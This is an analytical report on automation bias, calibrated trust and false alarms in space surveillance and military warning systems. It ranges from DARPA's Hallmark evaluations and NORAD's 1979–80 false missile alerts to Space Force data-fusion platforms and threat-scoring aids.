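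An observer at an early event marked each conversation on a floor plan and found that the chief, the space lead and the planning lead talked often, while the planner was relatively isolated. Chat records from the second event showed that the planner and the space lead seldom used chat. If an analyst withdraws a maneuver flag, people outside the main conversation may keep planning around it, though Dominguez and colleagues don't report that this happened.

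Hallmark's users also wanted to set their own alerts. They asked for a "watch box" they could draw around a region of space and a "defensive bubble" around a satellite. Both resemble the detachment's whiteboard design and carry the same risk, because an event outside the box or bubble would raise no alert.

There was also evidence of undertrust, but only in general terms. Dominguez and colleagues say that one slow tool, or one that "delivers a strange answer", is enough to wreck an operator's trust and increase frustration with the entire system. The Phase 1 software combined ten tools, so an operator might reject nine good ones because of the tenth. Rejecting them all would be more reasonable if the tools shared a data feed, since a strange answer from one could mean they all had bad data. But lost trust can also lead to more careful checking, as it did among Manzey's students, and nobody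 can say which effect was larger without counts of operators' decisions.

### What Hallmark measured and published

In DARPA's *Hallmark Seeks to Revolutionize U.S. Space Enterprise Command and Control* (2018), Fred Kennedy, who directed the office in charge of Hallmark, complained that everyone claims to build better interfaces and asked how anyone measures "better". He said quantitative methods should be able to measure operators' cognitive performance accurately and reliably.

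The evaluators collected a lot of data for this purpose, and some of it could have revealed how operators treated a wrong alert:

| What they measured | How they measured it | What it could show about a wrong alert |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Surveys, and in Phase 2 questions during a pause in the simulation | Whether operators believed something false |
| Workload | Ratings of mental effort; a pulse-reading wristband and an eye tracker in Phase 1 | Whether errors came when operators were busiest |
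| Trust | Two standard questionnaires | How much operators said they trusted the software |
| Grasp of ground truth | Space experts compared operators' briefings and plans with the scripted events | Whether the error reached the commander |
| Activity | Logs of chat and tool use | Whether operators asked for more analysis |

The trust questionnaires would probably have been the least useful of these, since stated trust did not reliably predict how carefully Manzey's students checked. The expert reviews come closest to measuring the harm from a wrong alert. Eye-tracking data might have shown whether operators looked at contradictory evidence, but the evaluators stopped collecting it after Phase 1 because they considered it supplementary to the program's main goals.

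Neither DARPA nor Dominguez and colleagues give scores for any of these measures. Fuller results may be in the separate technical reports the toolkit cites, including a final report on Phase 1 by Northrop Grumman, one of the evaluators. The published findings describe what operators needed, who talked to whom and what the program's managers would do differently. They don't show whether awareness improved from one cycle to the next, or whether any tool helped operators recognize a threat.

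Developers also kept postponing basic features such as sorting tables, so operators spent much of the feedback time talking about sorting and search. A low awareness score might therefore have reflected an awkward interface as much as misplaced trust.

For Phase 2, the evaluators designed an experiment directly relevant to calibrated trust. Some conjunction alerts would state the software's confidence, for example that it predicted a conjunction "with medium confidence", and others would not. The evaluators would then compare operators' awareness and the quality of their plans. They also planned to compare software that offered possible responses unasked with software that waited for a request. The toolkit does not report results for either comparison.

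Even a clear result would not have shown whether operators had automation bias, because the experiment varied what the alert displayed but not whether the alert was right. If operators planned better when they saw the confidence level, they might have been dismissing doubtful alerts or acting faster on good ones. The term "medium confidence" is also ambiguous, because it could describe a well-tracked pass with a moderate risk or a poorly tracked one whose risk is unclear.

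### When software chooses where to look

Another experiment tested whether people do better when software directs sensors to collect data that helps answer a question, instead of data that makes an orbit estimate more accurate. Jaunzemis (2018) built a prototype with two schedulers for this test in a Georgia Tech doctoral thesis, *Predictive Sensor Tasking and Decision Support for Space Situational Awareness*.

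The conventional scheduler chooses the observations that should leave the smallest total uncertainty about where objects are. Engineers store this uncertainty in a table called a covariance matrix, so the method is called covariance-based. It minimizes this sum over all objects:

Σ wⱼ × Tr(Pⱼ) / aⱼ

Here Pⱼ is the covariance matrix that the software predicts for object j after the observations, and Tr sums the variances on its diagonal. Dividing by aⱼ, the orbit's semi-major axis, stops objects in high orbits from taking most of the sensor time just because their positions are naturally less certain. The operator sets the weight wⱼ according to how much object j matters.

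The hypothesis-based scheduler starts from questions such as whether a satellite's engine failed. It minimizes a different sum:

Σ wᵢ × Hᵢ

Hᵢ is the entropy of hypothesis i, a measure of how ambiguous or contradictory the evidence about it would remain after the observations. The operator now assigns weights to questions instead of objects. Jaunzemis expected this to improve awareness and reduce workload because people would no longer have to work out which orbits to measure to answer a question.

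With either scheduler, people could change the weights but could not assign a sensor themselves. If the software calculated that an object's position was already well known, or that the available evidence was weak, raising that object's weight might have no effect. The MACHINA interviewees wanted to set priorities and leave the details to software, which this design allows. But one of them also wanted to approve the schedule, and users of the prototype could not overrule it in that way.

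Separate computer simulations, without human users, show why that might matter. In one, a satellite's engine exploded as the satellite was leaving low orbit. Sensors soon found debris that could have come from an explosion or a collision with one of three other objects. A simple scheduler that minimized total entropy ruled out the other explanations and wrongly concluded that the satellite had collided with the one remaining object, without confirming that this object was missing. A second scheduler, which let opposing sides of each hypothesis take turns choosing observations, found the object intact in its usual orbit and correctly concluded that there had been an explosion.

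Jaunzemis describes the simple scheduler's failure as confirmation bias, the tendency to settle on a favored explanation without testing it. The question would have looked settled to an analyst who relied on the scheduler's result. Reading every observation would not have helped her, because the scheduler never requested the one that mattered, so her best defense would have been to ask what evidence was missing.

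*Cognitive Systems Engineering Applied to Decision Support in Space Situational Awareness* (Jaunzemis, Feigh and colleagues, 2020) describes its human experiment as a preliminary evaluation and concludes that operators could address the hypotheses with both schedulers. This modest result is evidence that the prototype was usable, but it doesn't establish that the hypothesis-based scheduler was better. It also doesn't show how users would have responded if a scheduler had settled on the wrong explanation.

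### A prototype for defending satellites

Operators who are able to assess sensor schedules may still have little practice in judging an attack. In *Specifying Space Defense Operator Interfaces through the Application of Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT), Oryschak (2020) argues that the US military traditionally trained satellite operators for routine maintenance. Because nobody contested their satellites, they did not develop expertise in urgent threats. They also had to look for signs of hostile intent in incomplete and irregular observations of foreign satellites.

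If this is right, years of service are a poor guide to how well an operator can judge a threat score. Oryschak described the situation in 2020, soon after the Space Force was created, and training may have changed since.

Oryschak interviewed operators about how they make decisions and used their answers to design a clickable mock-up for managing a satellite under threat. The scenario had two spacecraft in geostationary orbit. Panels showed the satellite's condition, intelligence about the other spacecraft, the mission's goals and the zones where the satellite would be vulnerable. When the user chose a maneuver, another panel projected how it would change the limits on the rest of the mission.

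This layout follows ecological interface design, a method that tries to show how low-level facts connect to high-level goals. An operator who sees how a dodge would affect the rest of the mission has a reason to pause before acting on a weak warning. The same information might also make her hesitate when the warning is right.

Oryschak showed space operators the mock-ups, assessed their validity and listed suggested improvements. Such a review can establish whether a display has the information operators say they need. Oryschak would have had to compare the decisions of operators with and without the display, in cases with a known answer, to learn whether it improves them.

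### The missing measurement

None of these projects published a controlled measurement of automation bias among space warning crews, such as the share of operators who followed a wrong maneuver flag or threat score, or who missed an event because the software did not report it. One may exist elsewhere, for instance in restricted military reports.

The gap extends to commercial operators. Stilwell and colleagues propose bringing aviation's crew training and safety practices to space operations. They draw their evidence mainly from air traffic control research, much of which is internal to government. They want space organizations to collect data on human performance before a serious accident forces them to.

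Their summary of research on tiredness is useful for measuring alarm fatigue. Alertness dips between about three and five in the morning for people who normally sleep at night, and monotonous or partly automated work causes more mental fatigue than intense work. During the Second World War, radar operators became less likely to detect signals the longer they were on watch. If an analyst is slow to open a maneuver flag at four in the morning, the cause may be repeated false alarms or ordinary tiredness. Researchers would have to record the hour and how long she had been on shift to tell the difference.

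Researchers could test for automation bias directly on a simulated operations floor like Hallmark's. To test for commission errors, they could insert a false maneuver flag into a scenario and leave tracking data that contradict it on another screen. Other crews would get the same data without the flag as a baseline. The researchers could also include a real maneuver that the software fails to report, to test for omission errors.

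Finding enough operators would be harder. If eight operators faced a false flag and none followed it, the true rate of following such flags could still be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers would need about 36 operators, all of whom rejected the flag, to show that the rate was below 8%, roughly how often the West Point cadets followed wrong advice about airplanes. They could not reach that number by testing the same few people repeatedly, because an operator who discovers one planted error will start looking for the next.

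## Case reports of military warning failures

Something close to this test happened by accident in November 1979. A simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on the live screens of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, while sensors that contradicted it kept working normally. NORAD had another false alarm in June 1980, and a Soviet officer faced one in September 1983. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

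The people in these five cases were on duty and believed that lives depended on their decisions, conditions that no experiment can reproduce. But the evidence is uneven, because official reports and declassified memos describe the NORAD alarms almost minute by minute, while the account of the 1983 case relies heavily on one man's memory.

### How NORAD checked a missile warning

NORAD relied on satellites and ground radars. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), the satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and the radars tracked the missile itself some minutes later. A satellite might mistakenly register a hot spot on the ground as a launch, but a radar should not detect a missile there. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from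 a submarine could take less.

Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD's own, the Pentagon's, the Pentagon's backup, and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. NORAD sent its analysis to the other three. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four, so an officer at SAC could check NORAD's analysis of a submarine attack against the sensor data.

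When a warning was unclear, duty officers discussed it in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and began taking steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever called one.

A second sensor can count against an attack by detecting nothing. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

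odds after no detection = odds before × (miss rate ÷ correct rejection rate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar detects 90% of single missiles and almost never raises a false alarm. If it detects nothing, the odds that a missile is real fall to about a tenth of what they were. A working radar would almost certainly detect at least some of 200 missiles, so detecting none would nearly rule out a mass attack. But a lack of detections is evidence only after a missile would have come into the radar's view.

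### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines. This figure comes from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded the explanation in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A headline from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives the total as 1,400 missiles.

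NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they followed the procedure for a real one. But according to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute because they had data straight from the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. In less than six minutes a threat assessment conference concluded that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps counted from a different starting point.

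By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that US bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown's version is probably closer to the truth. He had reason to sound reassuring, but his memo was secret and Carter could check it.

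Launching the aircraft was a commission error, although a limited one that the crews could reverse by landing. Brown listed the launches among the things that needed correction. But the officers were right on the most important decision, which was whether to treat the attack as real.

Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software that simulated an attack during a test had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The test was supposed to use an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the incident and had not received the money. Afterwards, as GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports, a separate test center went up at a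 cost of $16 million. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

The simulation was convincing because engineers had built it to look like an attack. An officer who had only NORAD's display might have been unable to reject it quickly.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC controller nevertheless sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union. Later, the Pentagon's display showed an attack from submarines.

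Air Force personnel later told Senate investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and SAC and the Pentagon were seeing different data.

NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff had no display of their outgoing messages, so they could not see what SAC was seeing.

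Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning recurred. Some SAC crews started their engines again. GAO counts this as another threat assessment conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, puts it below that level, and Hart and Goldwater do not count it either.

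SAC's engine starts on 3 June were again a limited commission error, and a minor one compared with losing the bombers on the ground. The takeoff of an airborne command post in the Pacific is harder to classify. The Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the checklist for such a conference led the command post to take off, after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong. By then nobody in charge of the warning believed it, which shows that an organization can act on a false alert without anyone showing automation bias.

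Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had caught the machine's mistake and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. But they also described "an air of confusion" after the officers decided that the data were wrong, and raised the possibility that a real attack might have arrived while the officers were looking for the fault. An officer who has just identified a string of false missiles could easily mistake the first real one for another false one.

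Until then, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. The new rules required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first. This should prevent needless alerts, but it takes up some of the few minutes bombers would have to escape. NORAD also changed the format of the test message and gave its staff a display of what they were sending.

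Comparing displays can reveal a fault only if the displays normally agree. In 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring and that NORAD's computers processed data differently from those at other command posts. Displays could therefore disagree even when everything was working, so a disagreement like the one between SAC and the Pentagon would be weaker evidence of a fault.

The best-known story about these alarms may be about the one in June 1980. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him first that 250 missiles were coming, then 2,200. Brzezinski waited for confirmation before calling the president, and a minute before he would have done so, Odom reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates Odom's call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The number 2,200 fits the faulty chip in June because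 it contains only 2s and 0s, but 250 does not fit because it contains a 5.

### Alarms about real objects

Two less famous alarms resemble orbital warnings more closely because the sensors had detected something real. One of them occurred early on 3 October 1979, when one of three radars on the West Coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes listening to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

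The object was an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The radar had tracked a real object, but the interpretation was wrong, much as a correct maneuver flag can lead to a wrong threat score. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with "high confidence", and that was also a decaying space object. "High confidence" evidently described how well the equipment was working, but an official could easily have taken it for the probability of an attack.

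The rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to move to a higher-level call that included Brown and Brzezinski. He held off because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed. He was right about the object, but he became certain partly by waiting until it was too late to respond. If the missile had been real, the same caution would have looked like serious undertrust.

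On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands during training. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when it became clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

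This warning resembles a conjunction alert whose collision probability falls as tracking improves. Early data left a wide range of possible paths, some of which reached North America, and later data ruled those out. Calling the warning false is misleading, just as it would be misleading to call a collision probability wrong because the objects passed safely.

### The Soviet officer of 1983

In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched missiles, five by most accounts. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to assess the warning and correctly told his superiors it was false. The satellites had apparently reacted to sun glare on clouds, according to UPI (2019).

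Petrov later said he had doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. He also had no confirmation from radar. But if Soviet radars worked like the American ones, they would not have detected real missiles until later, so the lack of confirmation in the first few minutes was little evidence of a false alarm. His early judgment must have depended mostly on what he expected an attack to look like.

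The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) follows the common reading of the Petrov case, in which one doubting officer prevented a launch. One correct decision doesn't show that humans are a reliable safeguard against faulty machines, though people often cite the case as proof. An officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night but would have missed a real attack. Petrov's reasoning was better than that, but it would have failed in a small first strike.

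Another officer might also have decided differently. Air Force technicians who inspected the same metal specimens for cracks differed widely in how much evidence they needed before reporting one, and there is no reason to think missile warning officers differed less.

Much would have depended on how likely the officer thought an attack was before the alarm. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his service that its main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). Some senior Soviet officials feared that the West would use NATO exercises in the fall of 1983 as cover for a strike. An officer who shared that fear could have reasoned soundly and given the same report of five missiles much more weight.

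The claim that Petrov prevented a launch also cannot be verified. He reported to superiors and did not decide whether to fire. If he had reported the warning as real, his superiors might have launched, or they might have waited for radar confirmation, as Brzezinski waited for Odom.

The NORAD alarms are better evidence that people can be a good safeguard, because different officers rejected false warnings of attack on several occasions. But they worked in groups, and most had working sensors that contradicted the warning, so their success doesn't show how well a lone officer would judge a warning without independent evidence.

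### The Vincennes and the disputed Aegis identification

The USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar, helps the crew identify them and guides missiles against them. In 1988, while the ship was fighting Iranian vessels, its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

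In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack. If this is right, the crew already had the evidence that could have saved the airliner on their ship, but only minutes to notice it.

The later West Point paper by Kahn and colleagues uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion and states that the crew "rejected this output". It cites the 2024 brief for this, so it is not independent confirmation. The brief also describes a different mistake, saying that the crew did not seem to recognize the information. Algorithm aversion would mean that they saw the correct identification and disbelieved it. If they overlooked it under stress, their mistake was closer to that of Manzey's students, who opened the right readings but failed to take them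 in.

It is also unclear what "identified" means here. According to the brief, Aegis can assign an identity to an aircraft automatically, or a sailor can assign one after looking at its position, speed and response to an electronic query. The software might have labeled the airliner as civilian, or it might only have recorded the correct altitude and transponder signal, from which the crew could have worked out what the aircraft was. In the second case, the crew had no correct identification to reject. The West Point claim needs checking against the Navy's own investigation, which is the proper authority on this point, before anyone uses the Vincennes as a proven case of algorithm aversion.

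### Patriot and the effect of doctrine

The Army's Patriot air defense system, which is similar in function to Aegis, was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in 2003. In one, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

In some of these incidents, Patriot could fire only after a person confirmed the engagement. The person did so even though the identification was wrong, which is a commission error. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission. Kahn and colleagues, who summarize the review, don't explain what other evidence the crews could see or exactly how long they had. If the display did not show that the identification was uncertain,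 the crews may have accepted it more because of the display's design than because they trusted the system too much.

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy taught their crews to trust similar systems differently. Both services' systems can leave identification to people, identify aircraft automatically, recommend targets, or fire unless a person intervenes.

| | Army crews with Patriot | Navy crews with Aegis |
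|---|---|---|
| Usual role of people | Supervise automatic engagement, the default in 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft |
| Training | Criticized as "rote drills" | Warnings that equipment can fail, and stress on the crew's responsibility |
| Failure | Operators confirmed wrong identifications | The crew reportedly overlooked or rejected correct information |

The Army chose its default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it, although success against enemy missiles was poor evidence of how well the system would recognize friendly aircraft.

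The table fits the idea that doctrine affects which mistake people make, but two systems and a few accidents can't establish it. The Vincennes was one of the first ships with Aegis, while Patriot had been in service for years, so familiarity might explain part of the difference. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from it.

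That manual also shows that distrust of a machine does not always lead to restraint. It warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty, but it tells the crew to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and the aircraft hasn't given the correct response. A crew trained this way could be properly skeptical of its equipment and still shoot at an airliner.

SAC's new rule after June 1980 is in some ways a clearer example of doctrine, because the required response changed while the organization and its equipment stayed largely the same. A space squadron can similarly tell analysts to report every high threat score immediately or to look for a second source first. Even with equally good analysts, the first rule will produce more responses to false warnings, and the second will produce more late responses to true ones.

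### Why famous cases can't give error rates

Most warnings never become case histories. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD and the other command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. They held another 147 over those 18 months to evaluate possible threats to North America. Together, these averaged about seven conferences a day. Only four alarms reached a threat assessment conference, and of those, the two caused by computers were the ones that became famous.

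Even the full count is weak evidence that disasters are rare. None of the 147 evaluations led to a catastrophic overreaction, but even if each was an independent test, the true rate could still be as high as 2% at the usual 95% confidence level. With about 100 evaluations a year, that would mean two catastrophes a year. Based on the four most serious alarms alone, the rate could be as high as 53%. The real rates are surely much lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from the safeguards rather than the number of alarms that ended well.

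The count cannot show how often these officers would have dismissed a real attack, because no attacks occurred during the period.

The Vincennes and Patriot cases became well known after people died. A crew that doubts a wrong identification and holds its fire may leave nothing for investigators to study, and a crew that accepts a correct identification attracts little attention. Someone who read only the accident reports would therefore conclude that people usually misjudge these systems.

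Official records are incomplete because NORAD kept no count of false messages from its computers and communications equipment before June 1980, though its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year. The public learned of another false alert, on 28 May 1980, only when the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. Scott Sagan of Stanford University, whose work the Archive summarizes, argues that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes and were slow to admit wider problems in their organizations. He also thinks the same alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

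The cases are more useful for finding ways a system can fail than for estimating how often it fails. For example, a test message that becomes an attack warning when one digit changes is clearly dangerous, even if the error rate is unknown.

### Comparing missile warning with orbital warning

An analyst who receives a warning about a satellite may have more time than a missile warning officer but less evidence about what the warning means.

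| Warning | Independent check | Time to decide | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile attack, 1979–1983 | Satellites and radars | Minutes | Start engines, launch aircraft or report upward |
| Air attack, 1988 and 2003 | Radar data and electronic identification | Minutes or less | Fire a missile |
| Conjunction alert | More tracking, sometimes the other owner's data | Usually days | Track again or move the satellite |
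| Maneuver flag | Another sensor or the owner | Often hours | Track again |
| Threat score | Good for position, poor for intent | From no time to days | Anything from more tracking to a military response |

Orbital analysts can check a radar's tracking data against a telescope's, as NORAD compared data from its satellites and radars, but comparing two companies' data is not an independent check if both use the same radar's observations. Even a perfect second sensor, though, would not have shown why the Soviet Union was launching missiles from the Kuril Islands, and it can't show why one satellite is approaching another.

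Officers identified both of the famous NORAD alarms as false by comparing processed warnings with sensor data that had arrived by another route, such as SAC's direct lines. This suggests a risk for fused data platforms, because a platform that gave analysts only the merged result would save them work but prevent that comparison. However, analysts with too many separate feeds may find a disagreement every day and stop investigating.

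Extra time helps only if people can use it to learn something, as they can before a predicted collision. An analyst who waits for a nearby foreign satellite's behavior to become clear could, like the Pentagon officer in October 1979, become certain only as the time to respond runs out.

NORAD and SAC could recover from some mistakes because their first steps, such as starting bomber engines, were reversible, unlike a missile launch. Moving a satellite is partly reversible, since the operator can usually move it back but can't recover the fuel.

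A reversible step by one side may still alarm the other. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the false alert of November 1979 was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to signs of an American alert and start a chain reaction, and an official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen. In orbit, a satellite that dodges because of a false threat score will produce a maneuver flag on another operator's screen. If that operator's analysts interpret the move as preparation for an attack, their response could seem to confirm the original warning.

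Knowledge of normal behavior helped at NORAD. Launches from the Kurils were not unusual, and the random numbers of June 1980 did not look like an attack. Analysts can similarly learn how a satellite usually holds its position or changes orbit, but they have far less experience of what an attack on one would look like. Expectations can also mislead. The Vincennes crew expected an attack that weekend, and an analyst who expects one during a crisis may see it in an ordinary maneuver.

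## Program documents and reporting on fused data platforms and threat scores

NORAD's officers could identify false alarms because some of their data reached them by separate routes. The US Space Force is now buying software that combines data from such routes in one display. Most public information about these fused data platforms comes from the offices that run the programs, the companies that sell the software, and reporters who quote both. They are good sources on what the software is supposed to do, but they have an interest in its success and seldom say how often it is wrong.

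### The platforms US space forces use

The 18th Space Defense Squadron tracks objects mainly with the Advanced Tracking and Launch Analysis System (ATLAS). ATLAS matches observations to objects, maintains the catalog, detects maneuvers and helps plan sensor time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Long-Delayed Space C2 System Ready for Operations* describes ATLAS as drawing on satellite sensors and ground radars to create one shared picture of activity in orbit.

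The Space Force accepted ATLAS for operations in September 2025. The commander of the squadron that maintains it called this a "revolutionary leap forward" in Space Operations Command's *U.S. Space Force's ATLAS System Achieves Operational Acceptance* (2025). Shannon Pallone, the executive in charge of the program, was more modest, calling it "really just the start" in Breaking Defense's *Space Force declares ATLAS space domain awareness software operational* (2025).

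The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), was less satisfied, reporting in March 2026 that ATLAS "as tested" lacked the minimum capability the Space Force needs before it can shut down SPADOC, the 1980s system ATLAS replaces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key Space Force C2 Upgrade Still Faces Issues* points out that the test took place before the Space Force accepted ATLAS, so engineers may have fixed some of the faults since. A spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *Space Force anticipates first Kronos C2 contracts in April* (2026) says nobody uses SPADOC "operationally" now. Both statements could be true, but neither shows which faults remain, and a Space Force official did not answer Air & Space Forces Magazine's questions about them.

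Ayre reports that in about six months of operations, ATLAS generated more than 22.4 million sets of orbital elements, each describing one object's orbit at one time. That is more than one set a second, so people can check only a tiny sample. Ayre also counts the launches and re-entries that the squadron processed with ATLAS, but gives no number for false maneuver flags or missed maneuvers.

The Unified Data Library is a shared store of space data that other tools can draw on. The Space and Missile Systems Center, the predecessor of Space Systems Command, described connecting it to Palantir software to integrate data "from across the space enterprise". Breaking Defense reported that Congress later told the Air Force's head of space purchasing to explain how he would integrate the library, after criticism from GAO. So the library's existence doesn't show that every operations center made full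 use of it.

Kronos, a separate program still at an early stage, covers battle management, intelligence and the command of operations. The Space Force split it from ATLAS in May 2025. Space Systems Command's *Space Force advances decisive edge in a contested domain* announces the first Kronos prototype awards, $499,828 to MapLarge and $1.43 million to Leidos. The prototype is meant to merge data from several sources and give users a single tool for planning intelligence collection, running live operations and reviewing them afterwards.

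Kronos may also take in software from the SDA Tools, Applications and Processing (TAP) Lab in Colorado Springs. Lt. Col. Collin Greiser, who manages the battle management program, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he wants a catalog of the lab's more mature tools so he can offer one when an operator brings him a problem. His comments don't show which of the tools watch crews use today.

US Space Command, which directs military operations in space, also uses Palantir's Maven Smart System. General Stephen Whiting, who leads the command, says in Defense Daily's *USSPACECOM Chief Tout's Maven's Role In Space Domain Awareness* that Maven is part of its Joint Operations Center and helps it manage the "adversary space order of battle", a list of an opponent's forces and what they can do. Keeping such a list is different from scoring satellites as threats, so Whiting's statement isn't evidence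 that Maven scores threats.

The U.S. military uses Maven far beyond space operations. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command uses it. CDO Magazine's *Palantir's Maven AI Set for Long-Term Pentagon Use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to make it a permanent program by the end of September 2026. Its users share a live view of the battlefield and can confirm or correct labels that AI has attached to objects. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

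### The AI framework and the planning summit

*Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) describes the three tiers of tools in the Space Force's March 2026 AI framework. Enterprise tools are general-purpose systems that the whole department can use. Functional tools adapt these systems to a profession, such as purchasing or testing. Mission-specific tools do one operational job, such as analyzing launches or helping missile warning crews identify the threats they are tracking.

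These tiers describe whom a tool serves, which is a poor guide to how much harm its errors could do. If a general-purpose tool wrongly summarizes a long report on a foreign satellite, it could mislead an analyst as badly as an error in a mission-specific tool could mislead a watch officer.

Bartley Stewart, data and AI officer at Space Systems Command, told reporters that the framework puts accurate decisions ahead of the adoption of AI. He said AI can help by speeding up responses, reducing mental effort, and increasing confidence in the data, and that improving any one of these improves the quality of decisions.

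Improving these factors doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. A display that made an officer more confident in a bad radar track would improve the third factor, confidence, but make her decision worse. The aid in Skitka's study presumably saved students some effort too, but it led them to miss events. A good tool should sometimes reduce confidence, slow a decision down or give the analyst something else to check.

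Space Command tried AI in its own planning at a summit in Colorado Springs on 18–21 November 2025. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) reports that more than 70 leaders attended and that four teams used three AI tools to help prepare the command's 2026 campaign order. Staff collected doctrine and manuals for the tools to work from and then verified the output, a process one organizer called "AI generated, human curated".

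The summit is only indirect evidence about threat alerts because the teams were planning a campaign, not judging a warning. Each team switched to a different tool on the second day, which would be useful in either setting because it could expose a mistake that only one tool makes. But if all the tools used the same outdated manual, they could all repeat its error, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were correct.

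Oxford reports that participants valued the number of options they generated and the chance to work together. A count of the errors the staff caught would have been more useful, though it would mean little unless some errors had been planted to show how many the staff missed.

### How observations become a threat score

*Decision Support Systems for Critical Space Infrastructure Assets* (Brown, Ciesielski and Chand, 2023) describes a decision aid in enough detail to trace how it gets from tracking data to a score. The paper bases the aid on a real approach between two Chinese satellites in geostationary orbit. SJ-17 came within 1.67 kilometers of Chinasat 6A on 1 July 2017 and stayed within 15 kilometers until 6 July.

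The team downloaded public tracking data for both satellites and wrote a program to find the upper and lower limits of each orbit's highest and lowest points. These limits defined zones around the satellites, which the program used to assign a proximity score from 1 (far apart) to 5 (close).

The team then added an on/off variable for jamming or other electronic attack. They had no measurement of jamming but assumed that SJ-17 had jammed Chinasat 6A. They set the variable to "on" when the proximity score was 4 or 5 and "off" when it was 3 or less.

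Brown and colleagues state this assumption openly, and it does no harm in a demonstration of how to join datasets. But an analyst who saw only the finished data would find two signs of an attack, a close approach and jamming, where there had been one observation. Because the proximity score completely determines the jamming variable, the second sign changes nothing:

P(hostile | proximity 5, jamming on) = P(hostile | proximity 5)

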